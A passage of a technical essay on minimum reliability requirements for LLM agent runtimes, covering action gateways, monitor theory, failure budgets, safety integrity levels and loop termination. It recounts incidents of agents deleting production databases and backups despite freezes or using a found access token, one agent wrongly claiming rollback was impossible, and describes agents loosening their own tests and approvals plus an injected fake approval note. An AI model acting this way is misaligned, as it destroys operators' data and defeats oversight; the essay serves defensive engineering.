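# Minimum Reliability Requirements for the Runtimes of LLM Agents Before Production Use

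## What an agent runtime is and what it can guarantee

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is such a model run in a loop, in which it proposes an action, receives the result, and continues until its task ends. The model cannot carry out actions itself, so ordinary software supplies it with information, executes the actions, tracks the state of the task and stops the loop. This software is the agent's runtime, which many engineers call the harness. Companies already use agents to answer customers, write code and process documents, and a mistake can wrongly transfer money or destroy data. How reliable a runtime should be before an agent does such work depends first on what a runtime can guarantee, and some of the guarantees operators most want are impossible for any runtime to provide.

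### One turn of the loop

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. The agent has four tools, which are functions the runtime can execute at the model's request. One looks up an order, one retrieves the shop's refund policy, one issues a refund, and one sends the customer a message. Refunds over $100 need an employee's approval. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The agent's work on this complaint, from start to a recorded end state, is a run.

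*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes the loop in three steps: plan, act, observe. Questions of reliability require smaller steps, because different things go wrong at different points. If the agent has already looked up the order, for example, the next turn runs as follows.

1. The runtime assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: the shop's instructions, descriptions of the four tools, the customer's message and the order record from the previous turn. The model carries nothing over between turns by itself, so anything the runtime leaves out is simply absent.
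2. The model proposes a tool call. This is a short piece of structured text naming the refund tool, the order number and the amount, $60. No money has moved yet.
3. The action gateway, the single point through which every tool call must pass, checks the proposal. Does the order belong to this customer? Is the amount no more than the customer paid? Is it within $100, or is there an approval on file?
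4. The tool runs. The runtime sends the request to the payment service with a credential that the model never receives. The payment is a side effect, a change outside the runtime.
5. The result returns. The runtime records the payment service's reply and adds it to the context.
6. The runtime decides whether to continue. It checks its halting rules, such as a maximum number of turns. If the model has produced a closing message and no further tool call, the run ends. Otherwise the loop goes back to the first step.

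If the gateway refuses the call, the runtime can return the refusal to the model as a result instead of ending the run. The model may then propose something else, such as passing the complaint to an employee.

The agent has three distinct parts. The model interprets the complaint and picks a response. The tools change things in the world, often on another company's systems. The runtime sits between them, and programmers can read, test and correct it line by line, which nobody can do with a model.

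*AI Harness Engineering* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) makes a similar division for agents that write software. It expresses an agent's capability as C_system = F(C_model, C_harness, C_environment, T), where the environment is the project the agent works on and T is the range of tasks. The paper leaves F unspecified, so the formula is mainly a warning against crediting or blaming the model for everything. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test that gives this warning some support. On 50 programming tasks, the same model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The difference is five tasks, so the exact ratio means little.

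Zhong and Zhu also divide the harness into eleven responsibilities. For each one, they name the failure to expect if it is missing and the evidence it should produce.

| Component | What it does | Failure without it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task interface | States the goal, constraints and criteria of success | Work on the wrong goal | Task record |
| Context manager | Selects the relevant material for the model | Wrong files, missed constraints | Context trace |
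| Tool registry | Declares the available tools and commands | Failed or unsafe calls, repeated timeouts | Tool trace |
| Project memory | Supplies lasting knowledge of the project | Repeated rediscovery, fixes in the wrong place | Memory references |
| Task state | Tracks hypotheses, open questions and next steps | Drift and repeated work | Task-state file |
| Observability layer | Exposes logs, outputs and errors | Failures nobody can diagnose | Observation log |
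| Failure attribution | Separates what happened from its diagnosis | Random changes after an error | Attribution log |
| Verification protocol | Ties each requirement to a deterministic check | False confidence in success | Verification trace |
| Permission boundary | Restricts risky actions, provides approval gates | Unsafe runs | Permission record |
| Entropy auditor | Detects clutter the agent leaves behind | Stale documents, leftover files | Entropy audit |
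| Intervention logger | Records human help | Invisible human support | Intervention log |

Most rows also apply to the refund agent. The permission boundary enforces the $100 limit, and the verification protocol would confirm with the payment service that the money has been sent before the agent tells the customer. The entropy auditor matters less to a shop than to a software project. The table has no row for ending a run or for repeating a failed action safely. Zhong and Zhu mention runaway commands only in a separate list of resources. Making the same code edit twice usually does little harm, but paying the same refund twice loses money. Gertler and colleagues address stopping and retrying in one of their eight components, "execution runtime and lifecycle management", which consists of checkpoints, retries and timeouts.

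### Two words for one layer

The vocabulary is unsettled. The source-code study *Harness Engineering* (2026) treats "harness" and "runtime" as synonyms, defining the harness as "everything except the model: the runtime". Gertler and colleagues use "harness" for the whole layer and "runtime" for one part of it. Chase (2025), in *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, separates three kinds of product made by the software company LangChain. A framework gives programmers building blocks, a runtime keeps an agent going in production and lets it resume after an interruption, and a harness adds ready-made prompts, planning tools and file access. Chase concedes that the lines between them are blurry. Reid and colleagues reserve "harness" for the software that drives the loop and call the extra tools and memory a scaffold.

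The word "harness" also has an older use that causes confusion. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) distinguishes the agent harness, which controls an agent while it works, from the evaluation harness, which runs a system through test tasks and grades the results. For reliability, it is practical to use "runtime" in its broad sense, the entire layer around the model, because a check in one part of that layer protects nobody if it can be bypassed through another part.

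### Tendencies and guarantees

The shop can state its $100 limit in the model's instructions, or it can add code to the gateway that compares the amount with 100 and looks for an approval. The model usually follows the instruction, but it may not do so on every run. The gateway code guarantees that a $150 refund without approval never reaches the payment service, whatever text the model generates. Macedo's definition of an agent harness requires at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions, and Macedo ranks polite instruction as "the weakest of controls".

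*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exceed their authority, using 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases in which agents had done so. It tested four models in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs, with access controls left off so that the forbidden action stayed possible. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination of model, harness and effort to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high), and agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when exposed to malicious text (17.6%). Since the tasks reproduce situations that had already caused trouble, a shop should not expect a fifth of its refunds to break the rules. Still, even the best combination failed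 in about one run in ten, a rate no operator would accept from a payment limit.

The best-known case of an agent violating an instruction occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a declared "code and action freeze" and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The freeze, whatever form it took, did not remove the agent's access to the database. The agent then stated that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. The agent also wrote that it had panicked. Many readers took this as an explanation, but it is weak evidence about the cause because the same model generated it.

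Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that such a deletion "should never be possible", and that Replit was separating development databases from production databases "to prevent this categorically". An agent with no connection to the production database cannot delete it, however the freeze is worded.

An instruction can also fail because the runtime removes it from the model's context. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). On the real one it began deleting messages, and Yue could not stop it from a phone. Yue's explanation, which Willison reproduces, is that the large inbox triggered compaction,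 in which the runtime condenses earlier text to fit the model's limited context, and that the instruction was lost in the process. A limit in gateway code is stored outside the context, so compaction cannot remove it.

### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists divide promises about a program into two kinds. A safety property is a promise that a specific bad thing never happens, such as a refund above $100 going out without approval. A liveness property is a promise that a specific good thing eventually happens, such as every customer who is owed a refund receiving one. "Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, and a program can satisfy a safety property without doing anything useful.

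The distinction matters because the action gateway is a monitor, a mechanism that watches a program step by step and stops it when it is about to break a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

The argument starts from the fact that a monitor has nothing to go on except the run so far. It therefore has to judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor must stop it there, because it cannot count on later steps to put things right. And a violation has to show itself after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never act on it. Rules that meet these three conditions are safety properties. In symbols, let Γ be the set of acceptable runs and σ any run. Γ is a safety property if and only if

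σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

Here σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ, and τ is any continuation. In words, every unacceptable run has a point after which no continuation can make it acceptable.

The $100 limit has such a point, the attempt to pay $150 without approval, but the promise that every deserving customer gets a refund does not. After ten turns without a refund, the agent may still issue one on the eleventh, so the monitor never has grounds to step in. The monitor can also only stop the run, which would ensure that the customer never gets the refund. Schneider gives a similar commercial example, in which a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except serving that customer, but the seller can comply by doing nothing.

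Some promises of the "eventually" kind become enforceable once they have a limit. "Every run ends" is a liveness property, while "no run takes more than 30 turns" is a safety property that a counter can enforce. "No customer waits more than 60 seconds for an answer" is also formally a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it, because the customer goes on waiting after the agent is stopped. The shop can make the weaker guarantee that the agent starts no new action after the sixtieth second. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time.

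A monitor also cannot enforce rules that concern more than one run. For example, the shop may want to keep each customer's details from influencing replies to anyone else. Checking this requires knowing what a reply would have been if those details had been different, which a single run does not show. Schneider notes that monitors handle such cases by enforcing a stricter rule. The shop could bar the agent from opening any record except the current customer's, though this would also block some harmless lookups. In the extreme case, a gateway that refuses every action would satisfy every "never" rule the shop could write.

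A runtime can still guarantee that something will eventually happen, but only under assumptions about the outside world. Schneider's theorem covers mechanisms that watch and stop, while a runtime can also retry a failed payment or put the complaint in an employee's queue. The refund then arrives if the payment service recovers or the employee reads the queue, neither of which the runtime can ensure.

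### What a guarantee depends on

The first condition for even a "never" guarantee is that the agent cannot bypass the gateway. In April 2026, the rental-software company PocketOS lost its live database and the backups in nine seconds. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, reports the founder's account that a coding agent had found an access token, a string that works like a password, in an unrelated file and used it on the company's hosting provider, Railway. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the founder, Jer Crane, emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model. One call could erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. The error began in staging, a test copy of the system, but the token worked across environments,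 so a nominal separation like the one Replit introduced did not protect the live data. Similarly, if another tool can open a file containing a payment credential, the refund agent could make a payment without going through the gateway, even if the gateway itself has no flaws.

The agent must also be unable to change the gateway. Coding agents now edit parts of their own harness, and Gertler and colleagues describe how people could lose control gradually. An agent loosens a test, then gives a new tool permission to write, then turns off the approval requirement for that tool. If the refund agent can write to the file that contains the $100 limit, the gateway can no longer guarantee that limit.

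The tools also have to do what their descriptions state, and nothing more. If the messaging tool can attach store credit but its description omits this, the limit on refunds won't catch a $500 voucher. Schneider argues more generally that a rule against sending messages holds only if somebody has identified every way of sending one, including those deep inside the system. A correct description can also go out of date, since a tool may change after a team has vetted it and still be trusted as before.

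The runtime's own code can be wrong too. A gateway that compares an amount in dollars with a limit in cents will let through a refund of $10,000. Improving the model won't fix this bug, and only testing or proof will find it.

Even with all these conditions in place, an authorised action can still be the wrong one. Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes an agent that should update the address on account 123 but reads a support ticket with a typo and updates account 132. Every system involved reports success. Jones proposes a permission that covers one change to account 123 and expires after use, which works because the runtime then holds its own record of what the customer approved. The shop can likewise check that the order number belongs to the logged-in customer. But no gateway can check whether the kettle really arrived cracked, so the model or a person still has to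 judge that.

Within these bounds, the refund agent needs four guarantees above all. Every run ends, because the runtime counts turns, time and money and stops the run at a limit. No refund goes out twice, even when a crash or a lost reply forces the runtime to repeat a request. No action goes ahead without a record that would let an outsider reconstruct what the agent did and on whose authority. No refund above $100 goes out unless a person approves it. Code can enforce each guarantee because it takes the "never" form. The last one leaves a gap, since the runtime can hold a $150 refund indefinitely without any employee looking at the request.

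## How the required level of reliability is set

Code can enforce all four guarantees, but code has bugs, so an operator must decide how often each guarantee may fail. Safety engineers in industries such as oil and rail start by listing what can go wrong. They then judge how bad each event would be, decide how often they could tolerate it, and divide the work of preventing it among the parts of the system. Reid and colleagues take the same view of agents. An operator may accept a higher failure rate where the potential harm is minor, so the same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments.

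### Grading what the agent can do

For each of the refund agent's four tools, the shop has to ask how much harm a wrong call would do and whether anybody could undo it. A mistake that is harder to undo can be less harmful. A wrong $5 refund is difficult to get back but matters little, while a deleted order database may be fully recoverable and still close the shop for a day.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action based on reversibility. R0 actions only read. After an R1 action, the operator can restore the earlier state exactly, and after an R2 action, it can restore that state except for a limited difference that it accepts. Destructive changes to internal data are R3 by default, and anything disclosed to outsiders is R4, the worst class. Calls that the classifier does not recognise are also R4.

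R1 applies only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the operator can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A refund fails the last condition as soon as the customer has the money, and usually the second as well, because the customer has to agree to return it.

Severity depends on more than the sum involved. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also considers how widely the harm spreads and whether anybody would detect the failure before the harm occurs. Excessive refunds are hard to detect because a customer who receives too much has little reason to complain. The shop might grade its agent's errors as follows, with limits it chooses.

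| Error | Harm | Remedy | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the wrong order | None by itself | None needed | 100 a day (1 run in 100) |
| Pays a wrong refund of $100 or less | Small loss, often unnoticed | Ask for the money back | 10 a day (1 run in 1,000) |
| Pays a refund above $100 that no employee approved | Larger loss, attractive to fraudsters | Ask for the money back | 1 a year |
| Sends a customer's details to someone else | Breach of privacy | None once the recipient has read them | 1 in ten years |

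These grades are judgements on which reviewers can easily disagree. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of the ratings matched the pair's own draft register, and another 67 were higher. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

Grading calls one at a time also misses harm that builds up over a run. Looking up an order and sending a message are each harmless, but together they can deliver one customer's address to another. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) reserves the top level of its severity scale for runs in which successive actions become more severe. Waghmare and Sufi's software raises any outbound call to R4 once the agent has read data, unless the operator has pre-approved the destination.

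### The failure budget

The tolerable frequency itself cannot be calculated. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, notes that authorities, companies or society set it, and that any such figure implicitly accepts some harm. The offshore oil and gas industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years, and typically limits each single cause to once in 100,000 years.

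Once the shop has chosen its limit, it can calculate the required reliability. For example, the limit might be one large refund a year that no employee approved.

1. The agent handles 10,000 runs a day, or 3.65 million a year. One wrong large payment a year therefore allows about 2.7 in 10 million runs.
2. Suppose the model proposes such a payment in 1 run of 2,000. That makes five proposals a day, or 1,825 a year.
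3. The gateway may let through only one of those 1,825, so it may miss at most about 1 in 1,800.

In symbols, N × m × g ≤ F, where N is the number of runs a year, m the share of runs in which the model proposes the bad action, g the share of those proposals that the gateway misses, and F the tolerable number of bad actions that get through a year. Dividing the budget this way also makes it testable, because the shop would need roughly 11 million test runs without a failure to show a rate of 2.7 in 10 million directly.

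Engineers call the ratio between the unprotected and the tolerable frequency, here 1,825, the risk reduction factor. They can split it across several layers of protection. In Lundteigen's example, a tank would exceed its design pressure once in five years, but the operator tolerates this only once in 10,000 years, so the required factor is 2,000. One safety function that fails at most once in 2,000 demands would achieve this, as would one that fails once in 100 demands combined with a second system that fails once in 20. If the shop's payment provider also rejects nine in ten unapproved large refunds, the gateway can miss about 1 in 180.

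The division is often the hardest step. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance on AI in road vehicles, assumes somebody has already divided the whole vehicle's risk target into requirements for the AI component. For the shop, the difficult number is m. The shop should estimate it from its own traffic, not from deliberately difficult tests such as the one by Zhang and colleagues. A change of model can also change m suddenly. If a new model proposes bad payments in 1 run of 200, the gateway may miss only 1 in 18,000 of them. A fraudster who finds a message that produces a bad proposal will send it repeatedly, so the shop should assume that m is close to 1 under deliberate attack.

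The number g needs some explanation too, because code that compares an amount with 100 gives the same answer every time. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), Zhao explains why a rate still makes sense: a fixed program fails on particular inputs, and nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive. For the gateway,

g = Σ P(x) · O(x)

where x runs over the wrong proposals, P(x) is how often each one occurs among them, and O(x) is 1 if the gateway lets it through and 0 if not. A bug that affects only refunds in Swiss francs matters as often as the model wrongly proposes refunds in Swiss francs.

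### When the two errors share a cause

The formula for g is easy to misapply because the gateway may miss more errors in operation than in testing. A tester who feeds it randomly chosen large refunds may find that it misses 1 in 1,800. In operation, the gateway receives the wrong proposals that the model makes, and whatever caused the model's error may also cause the check to fail.

Suppose the gateway looks for an employee's approval in the notes on the complaint, which the runtime also includes in the model's context. A customer writes "manager approved $150" in the complaint form, and the form copies the text into the notes. That line leads the model to propose $150 and also passes the gateway's check for an approval, so the gateway lets through every bad proposal that arises this way.

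Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula for how often two checkers fail together. If they fail at rates p₁ and p₂,

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. With error rates of 10% and 5%, joint failures occur 0.5% of the time under independence and up to 5% of the time if every error of the better checker is also an error of the other.

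The effect is larger at the shop's much lower rates. If p₁ is 1 in 2,000 and p₂ is 1 in 1,825, a correlation of 0.01 raises the expected number of wrong large payments from one a year to about 20. In the worst case, the gateway stops none of them and the shop makes five a day. A few hundred test cases are too few to rule out a correlation of 0.01. The practical remedy is to remove shared causes by design, for example by storing approvals in a database that only employees can write to.

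The same problem arises when a coding agent writes both the gateway and its tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes how a misread requirement ends up in both, so the tests pass even though the code is wrong. A second agent helps only if it works from the original requirement without seeing the first agent's code or reasoning. Even then, the two may make the same mistakes if they run on the same model.

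Using a second language model as the check is riskier still. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in choosing a checker from another developer, and the checker's own accuracy mattered more than its family. When they read each model's verdicts from its internal activity, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

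Errors can also cluster across runs. Reid and colleagues point out that many instances of one agent share every flaw in its specification, unlike employees who think independently. An agent allowed an average of one wrong payment a year could therefore make none for ten years and then ten in an afternoon, which a shop might find much harder to absorb than one a year.

### Why long runs raise the bar

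The refund agent finishes in a few steps, but other agents take dozens. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, a five-step run succeeds about 95% of the time and a 50-step run only about 60%. For 99% of 50-step runs to finish without error, each step must succeed about 99.98% of the time.

Independence is often a bad assumption here as well, and it can lead to underestimating or overestimating the share of error-free runs. Suppose one order record in 100 is corrupt and makes every step of its run fail, while all other runs are free of error. Then 99% of steps succeed, and so do 99% of runs. At the other extreme, if the same 1% of steps fail but no run has more than one failed step, only 50% of runs are free of error. The 60% figure, which assumes independence, lies between these extremes.

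Two features of agents complicate estimating a run's reliability from per-step success rates. Reid and colleagues note that models tend to lose track of a task over longer contexts, so a per-step rate measured on short runs may be too high for step 40. But an agent that sees an error message can often correct itself, so a failed step doesn't always mean a failed run.

For severe failures, the shop can set a safe limit for each payment attempt without knowing how failures cluster. If a run may contain up to five attempts, it can give each one a fifth of the run's allowed failure probability. This keeps the run within its limit because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. Multiplying the error rates of two layers, however, understates the risk if the layers tend to fail together.

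### Safety integrity levels

Other industries have a standard scale for such requirements. IEC 61508 (current edition 2010), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers assign one to each safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Lundteigen gives the permitted failure rates.

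| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The first column of figures applies to functions that a plant needs less than once a year on average, and the second to those it needs more often or continuously. IEC prints them as separate tables, and confusing them would badly mislead the shop. The gateway faces five bad proposals a day, so the second column applies. With a miss rate of 1 in 1,825, it lets through one wrong payment a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, which is some eleven times more than even SIL 1 allows. The same miss rate would fall within SIL 3 in the first column, but a vendor who advertised the gateway as SIL 3 on that basis would be wrong by more than three levels.

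SILs are attractive because they tie effort to consequences. A higher level requires a lower failure rate and stricter rules for how engineers design, program and check the function. The rules are useful because a programmer can't tell from a failure rate alone what to do. Aviation has a similar principle, with a target below 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) presents both as conceptual foundations for work on agents.

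The main objection to these schemes is that they assume somebody has specified what the system should do. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that hardware failure rates describe parts that break at random, whereas software fails because of its design. Developers of ordinary safety software address this through rigorous development, but that doesn't carry over to machine learning, where the design determines how a model learns and not what it learns. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) similarly points out that aviation rules require engineers to trace behaviour back to written requirements. Lundteigen states that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI, partly because nobody can review a trained model as they would review code.

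*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for with the far stricter SIL rates that railways require. The comparison is loose, since accuracy measures the share of correct answers and SILs limit hazards per hour, but a model that errs once in 100 decisions would fall far short of SIL 4 in any units.

These objections weigh strongly against giving the model a SIL, but much less against using the method for the gateway, whose rule fits in one sentence and whose code a programmer can review. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) includes this arrangement, in which conventional safety functions guard equipment that an AI system controls. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues similarly that the safety case for a car can rest on a verifiable monitor even if the AI component fails without warning.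 The shop could reasonably use the method without assigning a SIL. It would still have to look for shared causes of failure itself, because the method in IEC (2010) for quantifying common failures applies to hardware and would not help with a false approval in the notes.

### One floor, tiers or a human baseline

A regulator or a large company with hundreds of agents cannot derive every requirement from scratch, so it needs a general way to set a minimum.

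One minimum level of reliability could apply to all agents. The best argument for this is that people often misjudge which agents are dangerous. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's live database was working on a problem in a test environment, which most schemes would have graded as low risk. A universal rule barring agents from production credentials would still have applied. The argument against a single minimum is that no one number suits every agent. Khlaaf observes that aviation authorities certify a particular design under particular requirements, and that nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle. A failure rate acceptable for summarising meetings would be reckless for payments, while holding the summariser to the payments standard would make it needlessly expensive.

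Tiers based on autonomy and potential harm solve that problem by requiring the most effort for the most dangerous agents. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) supports this approach with incident reports about coding agents, in which catastrophic failures were associated with autonomy and write access to the surrounding system. However, the approach depends on grading agents correctly. Sufi's ratings matched the draft register only about half the time, and operators have an incentive to choose the cheaper tier. An agent can also change tier without anyone deciding that it should, for example when a programmer adds a tool.

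The last option is to require that the agent do at least as well as the human process it replaces. Unlike the other two, this option gives a reason for the number. If employees wrongly pay 1 refund in 500, requiring an agent to wrongly pay at most 1 in a million means keeping the employees even when the agent makes fewer errors. Engineers already do something similar in machine vision. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) cites work that derives requirements from the image changes that don't affect human vision.

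An agent with the same error rate as a human can still pose a greater risk. Reid and colleagues note that agents can fail faster than people can intervene, and that dismissal or liability cannot deter them. The agent must also be compared with the whole human process. If one employee proposes a large refund and another approves it, matching the first employee's error rate is not enough. Many companies have never measured the error rate of either the individual employee or the whole process.

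The most sensible approach is to combine the three methods. A universal floor suits guarantees that barely depend on the task, such as a limit on every run and a gateway the agent cannot bypass. Tiers suit numerical limits on harmful actions, provided that adding any new tool triggers a new grading. The human baseline suits ordinary, recoverable mistakes that a company can measure in both people and agents.

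### Keeping severe failures separate from task success

The limit on severe failures has to be separate from the target for average success, whichever method is used to set it. Suppose agent A resolves 97% of complaints correctly and never pays a large refund without approval, while agent B resolves 99% but pays one without approval in 1 of every 1,000 runs. B has the higher average success rate, but at 10,000 runs a day it would also pay ten large unapproved refunds daily, 3,650 times the shop's limit.

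Severe failures are hard to see in an average success rate because they are rare. In a test of 1,000 runs, one unapproved payment lowers the success rate by 0.1 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves a score near 98% by about 0.4 points.

The shop could instead weight each outcome by the money it gains or loses. If a correct resolution is worth $5 and an unapproved payment costs $500, B gains 10 cents a run over A from correct resolutions but loses 50 cents a run to unapproved payments, so the weighted score favours A. For money, this is a fair way to compare agents whose failure rates are well known, but those rates are rarely well known before deployment. A test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing none of B's bad payments, in which case no weight on those payments would change the result. Weighting also assumes that gains in one place make up for losses in another,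 which is hard to defend when the loss is the exposure of a stranger's private details and the gain is faster refunds for other people.

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) therefore propose withholding certification from any agent that fails a minimum safety standard, however high its average performance. Zhao sets a separate limit on severe failures, such as disclosing account information, for a customer-support service: the upper 95% confidence bound on their rate must be below 2.5% of conversations. Zhao calls the figure hypothetical, and at the refund agent's volume it would permit up to 250 severe failures a day. The shop also needs a minimum task success rate, because an agent that passes every complaint to an employee would meet even the strictest limit on severe failures without resolving anything.

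## Ending a run: step limits, timeouts, budgets and outside stops

The first of the refund agent's four guarantees is that every run ends. The model usually finishes by itself, but if the order lookup keeps returning an error, the model may repeat the lookup turn after turn. Each turn costs money and keeps the customer waiting. The runtime's halting rules have to end such a run whatever the model proposes.

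### How often agents fail to stop

The best-known figures come from Cemri and Pan (2025), who classified failures in 1,642 recorded runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents work on one task by exchanging messages. In their taxonomy, MAST, 15.7% of failures were agents repeating completed steps, 12.4% were agents not recognising that it was time to stop, and 6.2% were agents stopping too early. The models used in those runs are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

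Newer figures vary widely between systems. In *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026), which examined three open-source systems, runs that hit the limit on rounds made up 17.24% of failures in one system, 5.26% in another and none in the third. The first two percentages match 5 failures out of 29 and 1 out of 19, so they are very rough. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared MAST's categories with failures that developers had documented on GitHub and found that 63% of those failures were of types with no counterpart in MAST.

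For a runtime, it matters more whether the code would stop an agent that keeps going. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 6,549 agent projects for loops that could call a model or a tool repeatedly with no effective limit. Software flagged 74 such loops, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects. That is under 1% of the projects, but the true share is probably higher because the search covered only loops whose missing limit is visible in the source code. Popular frameworks offer turn limits, but programmers leave them out, disable them or attach them to the wrong loop.

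In 26 of the 68 cases, whether the loop continued depended on the model's own output. For example, when the model returns an empty answer, a virtual assistant published by the chipmaker Nvidia adds the line "Respond with a real output." and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. The loop ends if the model returns a non-empty answer, but Hou and colleagues do not count this as a limit, because nothing guarantees that the model will return one.

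Some agents stop when the runtime finds an agreed phrase in the model's output, and this method has the same weakness. *λ_A* (2026), a formal study of how agents are composed, examined 663 agent configurations on GitHub and found six alternative ways of ending a loop, including this one. Only 86 configurations set a maximum number of iterations, though some of the others limited rounds or relied on their framework's own stopping logic.

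### A proof that the loop ends

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the answer is "it ends" and stopping if the answer is "it never ends". Either answer would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist. Whether an agent will finish is even harder to predict, because its next step depends on text that the model has not yet generated and on replies from customers and outside services.

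However, Turing's theorem is about arbitrary programs, and the shop can write its loop so that it is easy to prove that the loop ends. The runtime keeps a whole number c, which starts at N.

1. At the start of each turn, the runtime ends the run if c is 0. Otherwise it subtracts 1 from c, and only then calls the model.
2. Nothing else changes c, so after k turns c = N − k. Since c never falls below 0, there can be at most N turns.
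3. The runtime abandons any turn that lasts longer than T seconds. The whole run therefore ends within N × T seconds.

The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even if the model is confused, manipulated or later replaced. It needs both the counter and the time limit. Without the time limit, the agent could wait forever for a reply during a single turn, and without the counter it could take quick turns forever. The remaining budget can replace the counter if every turn costs at least some fixed amount, such as a cent. Otherwise, turns could keep getting cheaper and the budget might never run out.

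The proof applies only if the code matches it. An error handler that calls the model without subtracting from the counter creates a second loop that the counter does not limit. A limit on an inner loop also does not bound the outer one. Hou and colleagues give the example of an agent with a turn limit inside a larger loop, where an evaluator keeps sending the work back and each return starts a new count. The counter must also persist across restarts, or a runtime that crashes and resumes every ten minutes could continue indefinitely.

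A command can also keep running after the agent's loop ends. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes Enclawed, a runtime made by Metere's company that supervises agents as they launch simulations on supercomputers. In one test, an agent ran a text-processing command without naming a file, so the command waited for typed input that never came. The agent's process stayed alive after the model's final reply until the command ended. Two agents stayed alive this way, for 941 and 1,461 seconds. The runtime now ends any background commands when a run finishes, and in the final test every agent exited within a second of its last reply.

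The drawback of this fix appeared in that final test, when one agent started its simulation in the background and then ended its turn with an empty reply, which ended the simulation too. An agent that needs work to continue after its run should have to request this explicitly, so that the runtime can give the work its own time limit.

### Limits on time

Time limits usually start with single calls. A call to a model needs two, because models often send their answers a few words at a time. An idle timeout ends the call if nothing arrives for, say, 30 seconds. It restarts with each new piece of text, so a very slow answer could go on indefinitely without a total timeout, which limits the whole call.

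Limits that look modest for a single call can add up to a very long run. Suppose a run may take 40 steps, the runtime attempts each step up to three times, and each attempt allows 60 seconds for the model and 30 seconds for the tool. The longest possible run is then

40 × 3 × (60 + 30) = 10,800 seconds,

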